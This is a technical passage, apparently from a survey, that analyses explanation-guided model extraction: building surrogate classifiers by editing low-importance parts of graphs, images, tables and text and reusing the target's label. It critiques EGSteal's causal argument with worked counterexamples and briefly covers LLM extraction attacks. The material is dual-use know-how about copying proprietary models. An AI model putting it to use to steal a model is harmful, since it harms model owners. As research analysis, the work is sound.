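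Ma and colleagues provide numbers for graphs. As a baseline, they trained surrogates on the target's predictions without its explanations, and then compared how surrogate and target ranked the nodes of each test graph. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of nodes, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. If there are no ties, a tau of $\tau$ means that the rankings agree on a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of the pairs, which gives the last column here:

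| Dataset | Fidelity | Kendall's tau | Node pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 76.2% | 0.15 | 58% |
| NCI109 | 74.4% | 0.13 | 56% |
| AIDS | 87.7% | 0.36 | 68% |
| Mutagenicity | 80.7% | 0.22 | 61% |

Random guessing would order 50% of the pairs correctly. These surrogates had finished training, so one at an early stage would probably do worse. Higher fidelity did not reliably improve the ordering. When the target network was a GCN instead, fidelity on the AIDS dataset rose to 91.6% while tau fell to 0.11. A builder therefore can't infer much from 90% label agreement about whether the surrogate and the target rely on the same atoms.

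A low tau does not prove that the surrogate's lowest-ranked nodes are decisive for the target. Two networks can rely on different sufficient sets for the same decision, and the set one network relies on may also be sufficient for the other. But the builder has no grounds for assuming this, and Carter and colleagues' experiment with two ResNet18 networks suggests that the assumption is often false, since the second network recognised few of the images reduced for the first.

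### When scores mislead

An explanation taken from the target itself can also be wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), an early warning about this problem, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image networks with random ones. An explanation of what a network has learned should change when that learning is gone. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test, but guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients at each layer, still produced much the same maps. The test is a weak one, since passing it shows only that a map depends on the weights.

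Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva compared Shapley values with sufficient sets. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one has a nonzero value. These values are exact, so the mismatch does not come from estimation error. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can rank above relevant ones for yes-or-no functions with arbitrarily many variables.

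A small example shows how this happens. A lender approves anyone who meets three requirements or has a guarantor. An applicant meets all three and has no guarantor, so the lender approves. The three requirements form the only minimal sufficient set, and the guarantor field is irrelevant, since adding a guarantor would not change the answer. Let $v(S)$ be the probability of approval when the features in $S$ keep their values and fair coin tosses set the others. With $d$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

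$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big).$$

Before any field is known, the probability of approval is 9/16. Learning that there is no guarantor lowers it to 1/8, a change of −7/16. If one, two or all three requirements are already known to be met, the change is −3/8, −1/4 or 0. The guarantor field is equally likely to come at each of the four points in the order, so its Shapley value is the average of these four changes, −17/64, or about −0.27. Each requirement gets 15/64, or about 0.23. The guarantor field therefore has the largest score in absolute value, even though it is the only irrelevant field. A builder who started with the smallest absolute scores would edit a requirement, and the lender would refuse the application if the applicant no longer met that requirement.

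A defender of Shapley values could reply that they measure an average effect, and that having no guarantor does lower an applicant's chances on average. The sign also helps, because a builder who ranks by signed value will put the guarantor field last and correctly edit it first. But this doesn't help with relevant features whose Shapley value is zero, because the builder can't tell from the score that they matter.

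*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes the problem partly to sets of features that should not count towards a feature's importance. One way to repair the scores is to let $v(S)$ be 1 if $S$ is sufficient and 0 otherwise. An irrelevant feature then always scores zero, because adding it to a set never makes the set sufficient, and each of the three requirements scores 1/3. However, this method requires working out which sets are sufficient, which the scores were supposed to avoid.

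These proofs show that Shapley rankings can fail, but not how often. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves the distribution of such functions to later research. A builder also does not need every relevant feature to rank high. In the previous section's worked example, A was relevant but could change as long as C stayed fixed.

### How faithful graph explanations are

In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) tested eight explanation methods on five graph datasets. They removed edges from a graph in order from most to least important, and compared the effect on the target's output with that of removing edges in random order. Their measure, pertinence, is the share of steps at which the ranked order did more damage than the random one. It should be about 0.5 for a useless ranking, but can be lower because ties count as failures.

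| Method | Classifying nodes | Predicting numbers for nodes | Classifying edges | Predicting numbers for edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| GraphMask | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Input×Gradient, which multiplies each input by its gradient, is one of the simplest methods in the benchmark, yet it did far better than GNNExplainer, which was designed for graphs. Nerini and colleagues attribute its advantage to its access to the network's weights. GNNExplainer did much better on node features, with a pertinence of 0.90 in node classification, so it is weak mainly at ranking edges.

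This partly supports the use of simple scores. It also gives Graph-CAM some indirect support, because in a network that averages its nodes and applies a weighted sum, Graph-CAM equals Input×Gradient at the last layer, up to a constant factor. But Nerini and colleagues did not test Graph-CAM, and their tasks concerned single nodes and edges, while EGSteal classifies whole graphs. The good result for guided backpropagation is also a reason for caution, because that method did poorly in the 2018 tests on images.

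Results like these depend on how edges are removed. In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) distinguish between deleting an edge from the graph and keeping it but blocking its message. Suppose a node averages the messages from three neighbours, and the third message is 6. Deleting the first two edges gives an average of 6, while keeping them and setting their messages to zero gives an average of 2. The two kinds of removal are equivalent in a GIN, a type of network that adds messages without rescaling them, but they can differ in networks that average messages or weight them by attention.

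Di Mauro and colleagues used Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients while gradually switching the edges on, to build rankings for two kinds of removal, deleting edges and blocking messages. They tested each ranking under both kinds, and in nine of eleven combinations of dataset and network, each did better under the kind used to build it. A common implementation of GNNExplainer blocks messages, and in seven of the eleven combinations its rankings scored differently when the researchers deleted the edges instead. A builder who deletes bonds therefore needs scores that measure the effect of deletion. Nerini and colleagues tested by deletion, so GNNExplainer might have scored differently in their benchmark if they had blocked messages, though the direction of the difference varied between datasets.

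The two studies also seem to disagree about how consistent GNNExplainer is across runs. Nerini and colleagues measured a stability of at least 0.96 for its edge scores, while Di Mauro and colleagues found that repeated runs on one graph often produced weakly correlated rankings. Both can be right, because the stability measure compares the sizes of the scores. If two edges score 0.50 and 0.52 in one run and swap scores in the next, stability is still 0.98, although the ranking has reversed. A builder who edits the lowest-ranked part of the graph relies on the order of the scores rather than their sizes.

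Some researchers try to improve the importance scores, while others try to improve the tests used to evaluate them. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) presents SeeExplainer, which addresses the problem of features that matter only in combination by accounting for the joint effects of edges. In its developers' own experiments, it improved fidelity, which here means how well an explanation matches the model. Di Mauro and colleagues list GInX-Eval among the improvements to the tests. Removing edges can produce graphs unlike any the model was trained on, so GInX-Eval retrains the model on the altered graphs. They also cite work from 2026 in which researchers constructed explanations that score well on faithfulness without explaining the model.

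Deletion tests like these check only the top-ranked edges, so they don't show whether the low-ranked part is safe for the builder to edit. A ranking can put one damaging edge first and still put another edge that the label depends on near the end. Sufficiency tests, which keep the top-ranked edges and remove all the others, are closer to what the builder needs. But they involve only one change to the low-ranked part, as when Carter and colleagues left 95% of each image blank. A graph that keeps its label in such a test can still get a different one when the builder rewires the low-ranked nodes instead of removing their edges.

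## Ways of editing graphs, images, tables and text

After picking the features to edit, a builder has to decide how to change them, and the options depend on the type of data. An atom can be removed from a molecule, but a pixel in a photograph has to be given another colour. Many edits also create inputs that could never occur, such as a molecule with an impossible bond or a 20-year-old who has lived at the same address for 30 years. Part of the surrogate's training is then wasted on cases it will never be used for, and the reused label is hard to trust because the target's training data contained nothing similar.

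### Graphs

EGSteal, Ma and colleagues' method for copying molecule classifiers, edits low-scoring nodes in two ways. Node dropping deletes a random fraction $\beta$ of them and their edges. Edge perturbation keeps all the nodes and randomly changes the edges at the low-scoring ones. Both leave the high-scoring nodes and the edges between them unchanged. Each queried graph yields $K$ edited graphs, which all get the original label.

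Suppose that a molecule has 20 atoms, that the builder may edit the lowest-scoring 30% of them ($\alpha=0.3$), and that $\beta=0.5$. The builder selects 6 atoms and deletes 3 of those, which they can do in

$$\binom{6}{3}=\frac{6\cdot 5\cdot 4}{3\cdot 2\cdot 1}=20$$

ways. One query can therefore produce 20 distinct edited graphs with 17 atoms each, or slightly fewer if the molecule is symmetrical and some of them coincide. No other value of $\beta$ gives as many, since deleting two or four atoms gives 15 variants and deleting one or five gives 6. All 20 graphs contain the same 14 high-scoring atoms, so they add much less variety than 20 new molecules would.

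Edge perturbation offers far more variants. Six atoms form 15 pairs, and each pair can have a bond or not, so there are $2^{15}=32{,}768$ possible patterns. Another 84 pairs link one of the six atoms to one of the other 14. Ma and colleagues don't make clear whether EGSteal changes these as well. If it does, the edits affect the atoms the builder meant to protect, as deletions of neighbouring atoms do. Ma and colleagues don't report the values of $\beta$ or $K$, so it is unclear how heavily they edited their graphs.

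EGSteal also trains the surrogate to rank nodes in the same order as the target, so every edited graph needs importance scores as well as a label. Ma and colleagues copy the original graph's scores, leave out those of the deleted nodes, and assume the remaining nodes keep their order. If a deletion changes that order, the edited graph has the wrong ranking even if its label is right.

Random edits are a problem for molecules because, according to *MoCL* (2021), dropping nodes or perturbing edges rarely produces a biologically plausible molecule. In the many molecular datasets that leave out hydrogen atoms, deleting an atom at the end of a chain does usually give another real molecule, with hydrogen filling the gap, but deleting one from the middle splits the molecule in two. *MoCL*, which proposes chemically informed edits, gives the example of aspirin, where removing one carbon atom from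 the ring leaves an open chain that may have very different properties. Chemistry software could filter out impossible molecules without any queries, but Ma and colleagues describe no such check.

Even a valid edit can be too large to preserve a graph's label. *SoftEdge* (2022) points out that NCI1, one of the datasets in the EGSteal experiments, contains many graphs with very similar structures but different labels. These are the true labels, not the target model's predictions, but a target that has learned them well must also distinguish molecules that differ by only an atom or a bond.

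Several experiments have compared these edits in ordinary training, without a target model. *Graph Contrastive Learning with Augmentations* (2020) trains neural networks to give similar internal representations to edited versions of the same graph. Edge perturbation worsened results on NCI1 at every strength tested but improved them on COLLAB, a set of social networks. Node dropping generally helped on both kinds of data. *GraphVICRegHSIC* (2021) found that edge perturbation lowered performance on two biochemical datasets, while node dropping helped on one of them. Edge perturbation may do more harm on molecules because losing one bond can turn a molecule into a different substance, while losing one acquaintance changes little about a social network.

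*PAC Learnability under Explanation-Preserving Graph Perturbations* (2024) reports no such gap. On four molecular datasets, random edge dropping and random node dropping gave accuracies within one percentage point of each other in each of three sets of results. One possible reason for the difference is that edge perturbation adds edges as well as removing them, and a bond added in an arbitrary place may do more damage than a missing one. But the experiments also differ in other ways. The results are only indirect evidence for a builder, because the experiments measure how well a network learns the true labels.

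*MoCL* replaces a whole group of atoms with a bioisostere, a group with similar physical or chemical properties. The result is a valid molecule, but each replacement can make other replacement rules inapplicable, so the program must recheck the rules after every edit. *A Comprehensive Survey on Data Augmentation* (2024) describes substitution as especially suitable for molecules because such groups often determine how a molecule behaves. This is also a reason for a builder to be careful, since a target may well distinguish between two groups that a chemist treats as interchangeable.

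*SoftEdge* keeps every node and edge, and gives some edges random weights between 0 and 1. This avoids broken rings, but no real molecule has a bond of weight 0.4. If the target accepts only ordinary molecules, the builder can't query it with such a graph to check the reused label.

### Images

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *KeepAugment*, developed an early method for altering an image while protecting the part that matters. It starts with a saliency map, which gives each pixel $(i,j)$ a score $g_{ij}$. This score is the absolute value of the gradient of the class score with respect to that pixel, taking the largest of the three colour channels. A rectangular region $S$ then gets the sum of its pixels' scores:

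$$I(S)=\sum_{(i,j)\in S} g_{ij}.$$

The program computes this sum for every candidate region and sets a threshold $\tau$, which Gong and colleagues put at the 60th percentile. To blank out part of the image, it draws regions at random until it finds one with a sum below $\tau$, and blanks it. To change the colours or sharpness, it first edits the whole image, then draws regions until it finds one with a sum above $\tau$, and restores that region's original pixels.

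A 16-by-16-pixel square fits into a 32-by-32 image in $17\times 17=289$ positions, and the threshold allows about 173 of them. It excludes only the highest-scoring 40% of positions, so an allowed square can still cover some of the object.

On CIFAR-10, the protection raised the accuracy of Cutout, which blanks out random squares, by about half a percentage point. ResNet-18 went from 95.6% to 96.1%, ResNet-110 from 94.8% to 95.5%, and a Wide ResNet from 96.9% to 97.3%. Protection slightly lowered ResNet-18's accuracy when the squares were 8 pixels wide (from 95.3% to 95.1%) but raised it when they were 24 pixels wide (from 94.9% to 95.6%). Computing the maps increased the training time per epoch from 19 to 38 seconds, but using half-size images to compute them reduced this to 24 seconds with no loss of accuracy.

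These networks learned from true labels. A builder who has only the target's hard labels would have to take the gradients from the surrogate itself, which has the problems described in the previous section.

Kumar, Mileo and Bendechache (2024) argue that KeepAugment leaves a visible mismatch between the protected region and its altered surroundings, which deprives the network of useful context. Their method, *KeepOriginalAugment*, shrinks or enlarges the salient region, places it elsewhere in the image, and alters both parts. The results only partly support their objection. Combined with Cutout, the new method reached 96.6% accuracy on ResNet-18, half a point more than KeepAugment with Cutout, but it did slightly worse on ResNet-110 (95.1% against 95.5%) and the Wide ResNet (97.1% against 97.3%). It is also less suitable for generating surrogate training samples, because it alters the pixels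 that supposedly decided the label.

More recent methods replace the whole background. *ForAug* (Nauen, Moser et al., 2025) cuts the object out of each training image with a segmentation model, which finds the outline of a named object, and then uses an inpainting model to fill the hole with plausible scenery. During training, it pastes each object onto a background at a random position and a varying size. The background can be the object's own, one from the same class, or one from any class. Drawing from any class adds variety but makes the images less plausible than staying within the same class.

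The segmentation model can propose up to three outlines per image, and Nauen and colleagues choose between them with six trained classifiers. A good outline gives an object that the classifiers still recognise on grey and a background in which they no longer detect the class. A builder could run the same test on the target with two queries per outline, or up to six per image. If the builder then pasted the object onto a hundred backgrounds, the test would add at most 0.06 queries per edited sample. However, the target could still give the object another label on a new background, such as a lake, even if it recognises the object on grey.

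On ImageNet, ForAug raised the accuracy of one vision transformer from 69.5% to 75.5% when the rest of the training used only basic augmentation. With stronger augmentation, it did not improve the accuracy of a model of the same size. These methods are meant to stop a classifier from relying on the background, which can raise a surrogate's accuracy but lower its fidelity if the target relies on the background.

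*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) shows how strongly a network can rely on backgrounds. It uses Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto pictures of water or land. A network trained only on waterbirds over water and landbirds over land was right 33.4% of the time on its worst combination of bird and background. If that network were the target of a surrogate model, swapping backgrounds while keeping the original labels could give about two-thirds of the images in that combination a label that differs from the target's output. Training with swapped backgrounds raised the worst-case accuracy to about 92%.

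The same experiments suggest that the filling needn't be realistic. Scrambled pixels or a constant colour in the hole where the bird had been often worked almost as well as generated scenery. But that result is about learning the true labels, and scrambled pixels may affect a target model's output in ways these experiments didn't measure.

*A Simple Background Augmentation Method for Object Detection with Diffusion Model* (2024) uses Stable Diffusion to generate new scenery around the object instead of borrowing it from another picture. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, so keeping the object fixed in that version probably preserves its pixels in the finished picture but doesn't guarantee it. Pasting the original pixels back does guarantee it, but may leave a visible seam.

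Other methods use saliency to guide the generator. *SGD-Mix* (2025) picks a second image whose salient region overlaps with that of the first, combines the first image's foreground with the second's background, and smooths the result with a diffusion model. *MedDiffuseMix* (2026) does something similar for medical scans, then computes a new saliency map to check that the diagnostic region still stands out. The builder can run this check on the surrogate without any queries, but it then tests only the surrogate's saliency. *InstructMixup* (2026) uses a generative model to edit the salient patches themselves and blurs their surroundings. All three methods were designed for ordinary training. *InstructMixup* would be a poor choice when labels are reused, because it changes the part of the image most likely to have determined the label.

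### Tables

To edit a row of a table, a builder keeps the values $x_S$ in some columns and draws new values $x_F$ for the others. The builder can draw $x_F$ from its marginal distribution $p(x_F)$, which ignores $x_S$, or from its conditional distribution $p(x_F\mid x_S)$, which takes $x_S$ into account. The two distributions are the same if $x_F$ and $x_S$ are independent.

A lender's file might contain 100 applicants with only two ages and two lengths of residence:

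| Age | 2 years at current address | 30 years at current address |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 0 |
| 60 | 20 | 30 |

The builder has queried a 20-year-old and wants to keep the age and change the time at the address. Of the 100 applicants, 30 have lived at their address for 30 years, so marginal redrawing gives the 20-year-old this value 30% of the time, which creates an impossible record. Conditional redrawing draws only from other 20-year-olds, who have all lived at their address for 2 years, so here it creates no impossible records but no new ones either. For a 60-year-old, it would draw 2 years with probability 0.4 and 30 years with probability 0.6, so it could create a new record.

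When several columns are free to change, the builder must also decide whether to redraw them separately or together. Drawing income from one applicant and loan amount from another can pair a tiny income with an enormous loan. Copying both from the same applicant, as Ribeiro and colleagues did for anchors, keeps the two consistent, though they may still conflict with the kept columns.

Conditional redrawing needs a lot of data. The simplest way to do it is to find other rows with the same kept values and copy their free columns. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a review of explanation methods that remove features, warns that this works poorly with many columns or continuous values. Ten kept yes-or-no columns have 1,024 combinations, so a file of 10,000 rows has an average of about ten rows per combination. Twenty such columns have over a million combinations, so most queried rows may have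 no match.

Grouping similar rows is a rougher alternative. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), a case study on poverty estimation, reports that changing one column at a time produced ten-year-olds with graduate degrees. The researchers then divided people into eight groups, by four age bands and whether they worked in the formal economy. After changing someone's schooling, they drew new values for closely related columns to match. A builder can copy this approach only if the related columns are also non-decisive. If age helped decide the target's answer, raising the child's age to match the degree may change that answer.

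A generative model can learn the conditional distribution instead. *Harpoon* (2026) presents a diffusion model for tables and tests it on filling in missing entries and satisfying inequality constraints. The builder could treat the free columns as missing and use the model to fill them in several times. Filling every gap with a constant such as zero is simpler, but *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) cites evidence that doing so distorts the predictions of models trained on the filled data.

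Researchers who explain models disagree about whether to redraw features from their marginal or conditional distribution. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports an argument from causality theory that removing a feature should break its link with the other features, so conditioning on them is a mistake. That makes sense for studying what a model does with one feature in isolation, but the aim here is to train a surrogate. If the kept columns form an exact sufficient set, any permitted values in the other columns leave the target's output unchanged, and marginal redrawing gives more variety. If the kept columns are only probably sufficient, conditional redrawing keeps the edited rows closer to the applicants on whom the surrogate has to agree with the target.

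### Text

Someone editing a text can delete words or replace them. With four words that are free to change, deletion gives $2^4-1=15$ shorter versions. If each word has five possible replacements, replacement gives $6^4-1=1{,}295$ new versions. Deletion often leaves a broken sentence, and *Finding Structure in Language Models* notes that such input may no longer resemble what the model normally receives. A language model can suggest replacements that fit the sentence, but a fluent replacement can still reverse the meaning, as when "so" replaces "not" in "This movie is not bad".

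Importance scores don't reliably protect such words. Suppose that a classifier of film reviews gives the following probabilities of "positive", and that the words "this", "movie" and "is" have no effect:

| Words present | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| Neither "not" nor "bad" | 0.5 |
| "not" only | 0.1 |
| "bad" only | 0.2 |
| "not" and "bad" | 0.6 |

The word "not" alone is a strong sign of a complaint, but it turns "bad" into mild praise. Adding "not" lowers the probability of a positive label by 0.4 if the text lacks "bad" and raises it by 0.4 if the text contains "bad". The Shapley value of "not" is the average of these two changes, so it is 0, as it is for "this", "movie" and "is". The value for "bad" is 0.1. A builder who deletes low-scoring words may therefore delete "not". The target model would then give "This movie is bad" a probability of 0.2 and classify it as negative,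 while the reused label would still be positive.

The builder can keep a list of words that must never change, such as "not", "never" and "without". That would prevent this mistake, but a list can't cover every word that changes the meaning of another. "Hardly", "supposedly" and "if" can also change meaning this way.

None of the 2025 and 2026 work discussed here edits unimportant words and reuses the target's label without a new query. Zhao and colleagues sort attacks on text models into four categories, none of which includes this approach. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks*, had GPT-4 write film reviews and news items to train surrogates, which agreed with the targets on 86.7% of test reviews and 87.7% of test news items. But they queried the targets with the generated samples, including the extra ones made by augmentation.

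Methods for copying large language models also use a query for each new prompt. The usual process described in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) has no step for reusing old answers. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) includes an attack called QEDKS, which expands three starting prompts into 498 prompts from templates and 499 follow-up questions, using the whole budget of 1,000 queries. Reusing answers would be harder with a language model than with a classifier, because a written reply usually depends on many details of the prompt. If the builder changes "Paris" to "Rome" in a request for travel advice, the old reply no longer answers the prompt.

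The image and table methods above don't reuse a target's answers either, so EGSteal is the only recent method discussed here that does. For the other types of data, the risks in this table come from related uses of the same edits.

| Edit | Diversity gained | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Drop low-scoring nodes | Up to 20 variants when 3 of 6 nodes go | Broken rings and split molecules |
| Perturb edges | Thousands of patterns, even with 6 nodes | Impossible bonds |
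| Substitute a chemical group | One variant per applicable rule | The target distinguishes the two groups |
| Blank or alter low-saliency regions | Many positions, but the same object and scene | Mismatch between altered and original regions |
| Replace the background | One variant per available background | The target relied on the old background |
| Redraw columns from the marginal distribution | Any value found in the data | Impossible records |
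| Redraw columns from the conditional distribution | Only values that fit the kept columns | Few new records, and poor estimates if data are scarce |
| Delete words | 15 variants with 4 free words | Broken sentences and lost negations |
| Replace words | 1,295 variants with 4 free words and 5 replacements each | A fluent sentence with another meaning |

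## When the target's label carries over

EGSteal gives every edited graph the label that the target returned for the original. Ma and colleagues defend this with a causal model of the target, in which each input graph consists of an explanation subgraph that determines the prediction and a "style" subgraph that contains the rest. If the style subgraph has no effect on the prediction, the builder can change it freely and keep the label.

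### The causal argument

The causal model is a diagram with four variables: the explanation subgraph $G_E$, the style subgraph $G_S$, the whole graph $G$ and the prediction $Y$. Arrows run from $G_E$ and $G_S$ to $G$, because the two parts together make up the graph. Another arrow runs from $G_E$ to $Y$, but none runs from $G_S$ to $Y$. Ma and colleagues then invoke the independence of mechanisms, a principle of causal theory according to which intervening on one variable doesn't alter how the others produce their effects. For a target with parameters $\theta$, they obtain

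$$p^{\,do(G_S=G_S^i)}(Y\mid G_E;\theta)=p(Y\mid G_E;\theta)\quad\text{for every } G_S^i\in\mathbb{G}_S.$$

The notation $do(G_S=G_S^i)$ means setting the style subgraph to a particular value instead of waiting for that value to occur, and $\mathbb{G}_S$ is the set of its possible values. If the formula holds, the prediction depends only on the explanation subgraph, so one query gives the builder the prediction for every version of the graph with the same explanation subgraph.

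The diagram doesn't prove that the formula holds. A graph neural network computes its prediction from the whole graph, so a diagram of this computation would have an arrow from $G$ to $Y$, and the style subgraph could affect the prediction through $G$. Ma and colleagues leave that arrow out, and so assume what they need to show. For a target that always gives the same output for the same input, the formula implies that the explanation subgraph is a sufficient set. Whether it is one depends on the particular target and graph, so causal theory can't establish it.

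Applied to a single edited graph, the argument has three premises:

1. The high-scoring nodes contain everything that decides the label.
2. The low-scoring nodes have no effect on the label, alone or in combination.
3. The edited graph is one of the graphs for which the explanation holds.

If all three are true, the target would give the edited graph the original label. EGSteal also needs the remaining nodes to keep their order of importance.

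Ma and colleagues report no flip rate, and their stated limitations concern only the selection and colours of their figures. They measure the finished surrogates' performance, but a surrogate can improve even if some of its reused labels are wrong.

### A low-scoring node can decide the label

EGSteal's importance scores cover only the predicted class, so a low-scoring node may be the reason the target predicted that class. Suppose a target averages its nodes' scores for two classes, c and d, and deleting a node leaves the other nodes' scores unchanged.

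| Node | Score for c | Score for d | c minus d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 2 |
| Mean of all three | 1.83 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| Mean of nodes 1 and 2 | 2.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 |

The target predicts c, and the explanation for c ranks node 3 last. If the builder drops node 3, c's score rises from 1.83 to 2.5, but d's rises from 1.5 to 3.0, so the target now predicts d. Node 3 was the only node that favoured c over d, mainly by lowering d's score, which the explanation for c doesn't measure.

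Every score in this example is accurate and no node influences another, so a more faithful explanation of class c would not have helped. Ranking the nodes by the difference between their scores for c and d would have put node 3 first, but EGSteal's explanations don't include the scores for d.

This failure can't happen if one class's scores are simply the other's with the sign reversed, as in the earlier example of a "toxic" or "harmless" molecule. But EGSteal deletes a random selection of the low-scoring nodes, which can cause a different failure. Suppose four atoms score −3, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 for "toxic". Their mean is 0.15, so the target returns "toxic". The builder then deletes one atom at random from the lowest-scoring half. Deleting the atom that scores −3 raises the mean to 1.2. The atom that scores 1.1 ranks second from the bottom but supports the prediction almost as much as the top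 one does. Deleting it lowers the mean to −0.17, and the label becomes "harmless".

### Deleting a node changes the nodes that remain

The examples so far have kept the remaining nodes' scores fixed, but in a real graph network, deleting a node changes the nodes around it.

Part of this effect comes from the messages between nodes that the builder left alone. Di Mauro and colleagues give a formula for it by comparing the deletion of a set of edges $U$ with the blocking of their messages. In a layer that adds up weighted messages, let $c_{uv}(E)$ be the weight of the message from node $u$ to node $v$ when the graph has edges $E$, and let $\psi_{uv}$ be the message itself. After the first layer, the sums at node $v$ differ by

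$$\Delta_v=\sum_{(u,v)\in E\setminus U}\big[c_{uv}(E\setminus U)-c_{uv}(E)\big]\,\psi_{uv}.$$

Every term in this sum belongs to an edge that was kept. In a GCN, a common type of graph network, the weight is $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$, where $d$ counts a node's links, including one to itself. If the builder deletes atom 3 from a chain of three atoms, atom 2 goes from three links to two, so the weight of the message from atom 1 to atom 2 rises from $1/\sqrt{6}\approx 0.41$ to $1/\sqrt{4}=0.5$. The message is now 22% stronger, even though the builder kept both atoms and the bond between them.

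Di Mauro and colleagues measured the largest resulting difference in a class score over every possible set of deleted edges in a small graph:

| Type of network | Largest difference |
|---|---|
| GIN, adds messages | 0.000 |
| GraphSAGE, adds messages | 0.000 |
| GraphSAGE, averages messages | 0.410 |
| GCN, weights messages by number of links | 0.605 |
| GATv2, weights messages by attention | 0.715 |

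The networks were untrained, so these figures show that the effect can occur, but not how large it is in a trained model. Deletion isn't necessarily safe for GIN, the main target in Ma and colleagues' experiments, despite its zeros. The surviving messages keep their weights, but the deleted node no longer sends one, so its neighbours' representations still change. In a three-layer network, the change can reach atoms three bonds away, which is the greatest distance between any two atoms in a six-membered ring. Deleting one atom of the ring can therefore alter the target's representation of the other five.

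Deleting nodes also changes the number a network divides by when it averages over them, which can flip a label even if the deleted nodes contributed nothing to either class. Suppose a graph has ten nodes, of which five score 2 for class c and 4 for class d, and five score 0 for both. The means are 1 and 2. Many classifiers also add a constant to each class score, and if this one adds 1.5 to c, c wins by 2.5 to 2. Deleting the five nodes that score 0 doubles the means to 2 and 4, and d wins by 4 to 3.5. Ma and colleagues' formula for the class score has no such constant, so the division scales both classes equally. Edge perturbation avoids the problem because it keeps every node, but it still changes the messages between nodes.

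Low-scoring parts can also matter in combination. *GInX-Eval* (2023) tests graph explanations by retraining the model on altered graphs. On MUTAG, a set of molecules, the model still reached 85% accuracy after random changes to half of the edges. This suggests that many edges are redundant, and redundant edges are a typical example of features that are safe to change one at a time but not together.

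### Graphs unlike those the target was trained on

An explanation that holds for ordinary molecules might not hold for the odd ones that random editing produces. The causal formula covers every style subgraph in $\mathbb{G}_S$, but Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they have no access to this set and imitate it with random edits. If $\mathbb{G}_S$ contains only the surroundings found in real molecules, the formula can be true and still not apply to a molecule with a broken ring. If $\mathbb{G}_S$ contains every conceivable subgraph, the formula does apply to that molecule but is far less likely to be true, because the target was not trained to ignore broken rings.

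*GInX-Eval* includes a test for this problem. It removes edges that an explanation rates as uninformative and measures the model's accuracy without retraining it. Accuracy should stay the same if the edges are uninformative and the model copes with the altered graphs. If accuracy falls, the explanation may be bad or the altered graphs may be too unfamiliar, and the test can't always separate the two causes. For a builder, the label is wrong in either case.

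Blocking messages instead of deleting edges would keep the molecule intact, but Di Mauro and colleagues point out that this can produce internal computations that never occurred in training. Blocking messages also requires changing the network's calculations, which a builder with only black-box access to the target can't do.

### Whether the importance ranking survives

When they reuse the ranking, Ma and colleagues assume only that the remaining causal nodes keep their order. But the surrogate's training loss compares every pair of nodes in the edited graph, including any remaining low-scoring nodes, so the method relies on those nodes keeping their order too.

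The order can change even in a one-layer network. Suppose four atoms in a chain have the values 6, 2, 4 and 3, and the network scores each atom by adding its neighbours' values to its own.

| Atom | Value | Score in the full chain | Score after deleting atom 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | – |

Atom 4 has the lowest score, so the builder deletes it. Atom 3 then loses its neighbour's contribution, and its score falls below atom 1's. The reused ranking still puts atom 3 ahead, so one of the three remaining pairs is in the wrong order. The label may well be right, since every score is still positive, but the surrogate learns an incorrect explanation for it.

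### Hard labels can hold while soft labels move

In the example with five empty nodes, deleting them doubled the means. Suppose the other five nodes score 4 for c and 2 for d, and the classifier adds no constant. With the empty nodes included, the means are 2 and 1, and softmax, which converts scores into probabilities, gives c a probability of 73%. Without them, the means are 4 and 2, and the probability is 88%. The hard label is still c, but a reused soft label would be off by 15 percentage points.

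The causal formula is about the distribution of $Y$, so it would rule out even this change if the target's probabilities are taken as that distribution. A sufficient set guarantees only the predicted class. To reuse soft labels, a builder would need a stronger condition, such as

$$\big|f_k(z)-f_k(x)\big|\le\eta\quad\text{for every class } k,$$

where $f_k$ is the probability that the target gives to class $k$, $x$ is the original input, $z$ is the edited one, and $\eta$ is the largest error the builder will accept. The flip rate can't measure such errors, because it counts only changes of class. The average change in the probabilities would be a better measure.

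The choice of output to monitor also matters. In the three-node example, dropping node 3 raised the score for c from 1.83 to 2.5 while the probability of c fell from 58% to 38%. A builder who monitored only the score would think the edit had made the prediction safer. Di Mauro and colleagues found a similar reversal in trained GCNs on BA-2Motifs, a set of artificial graphs. They removed the edges that GNNExplainer ranked highest, either by deleting them or by blocking their messages. Blocking reduced the class score more on average, but deletion reduced the probability more.

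### Distance from the decision boundary

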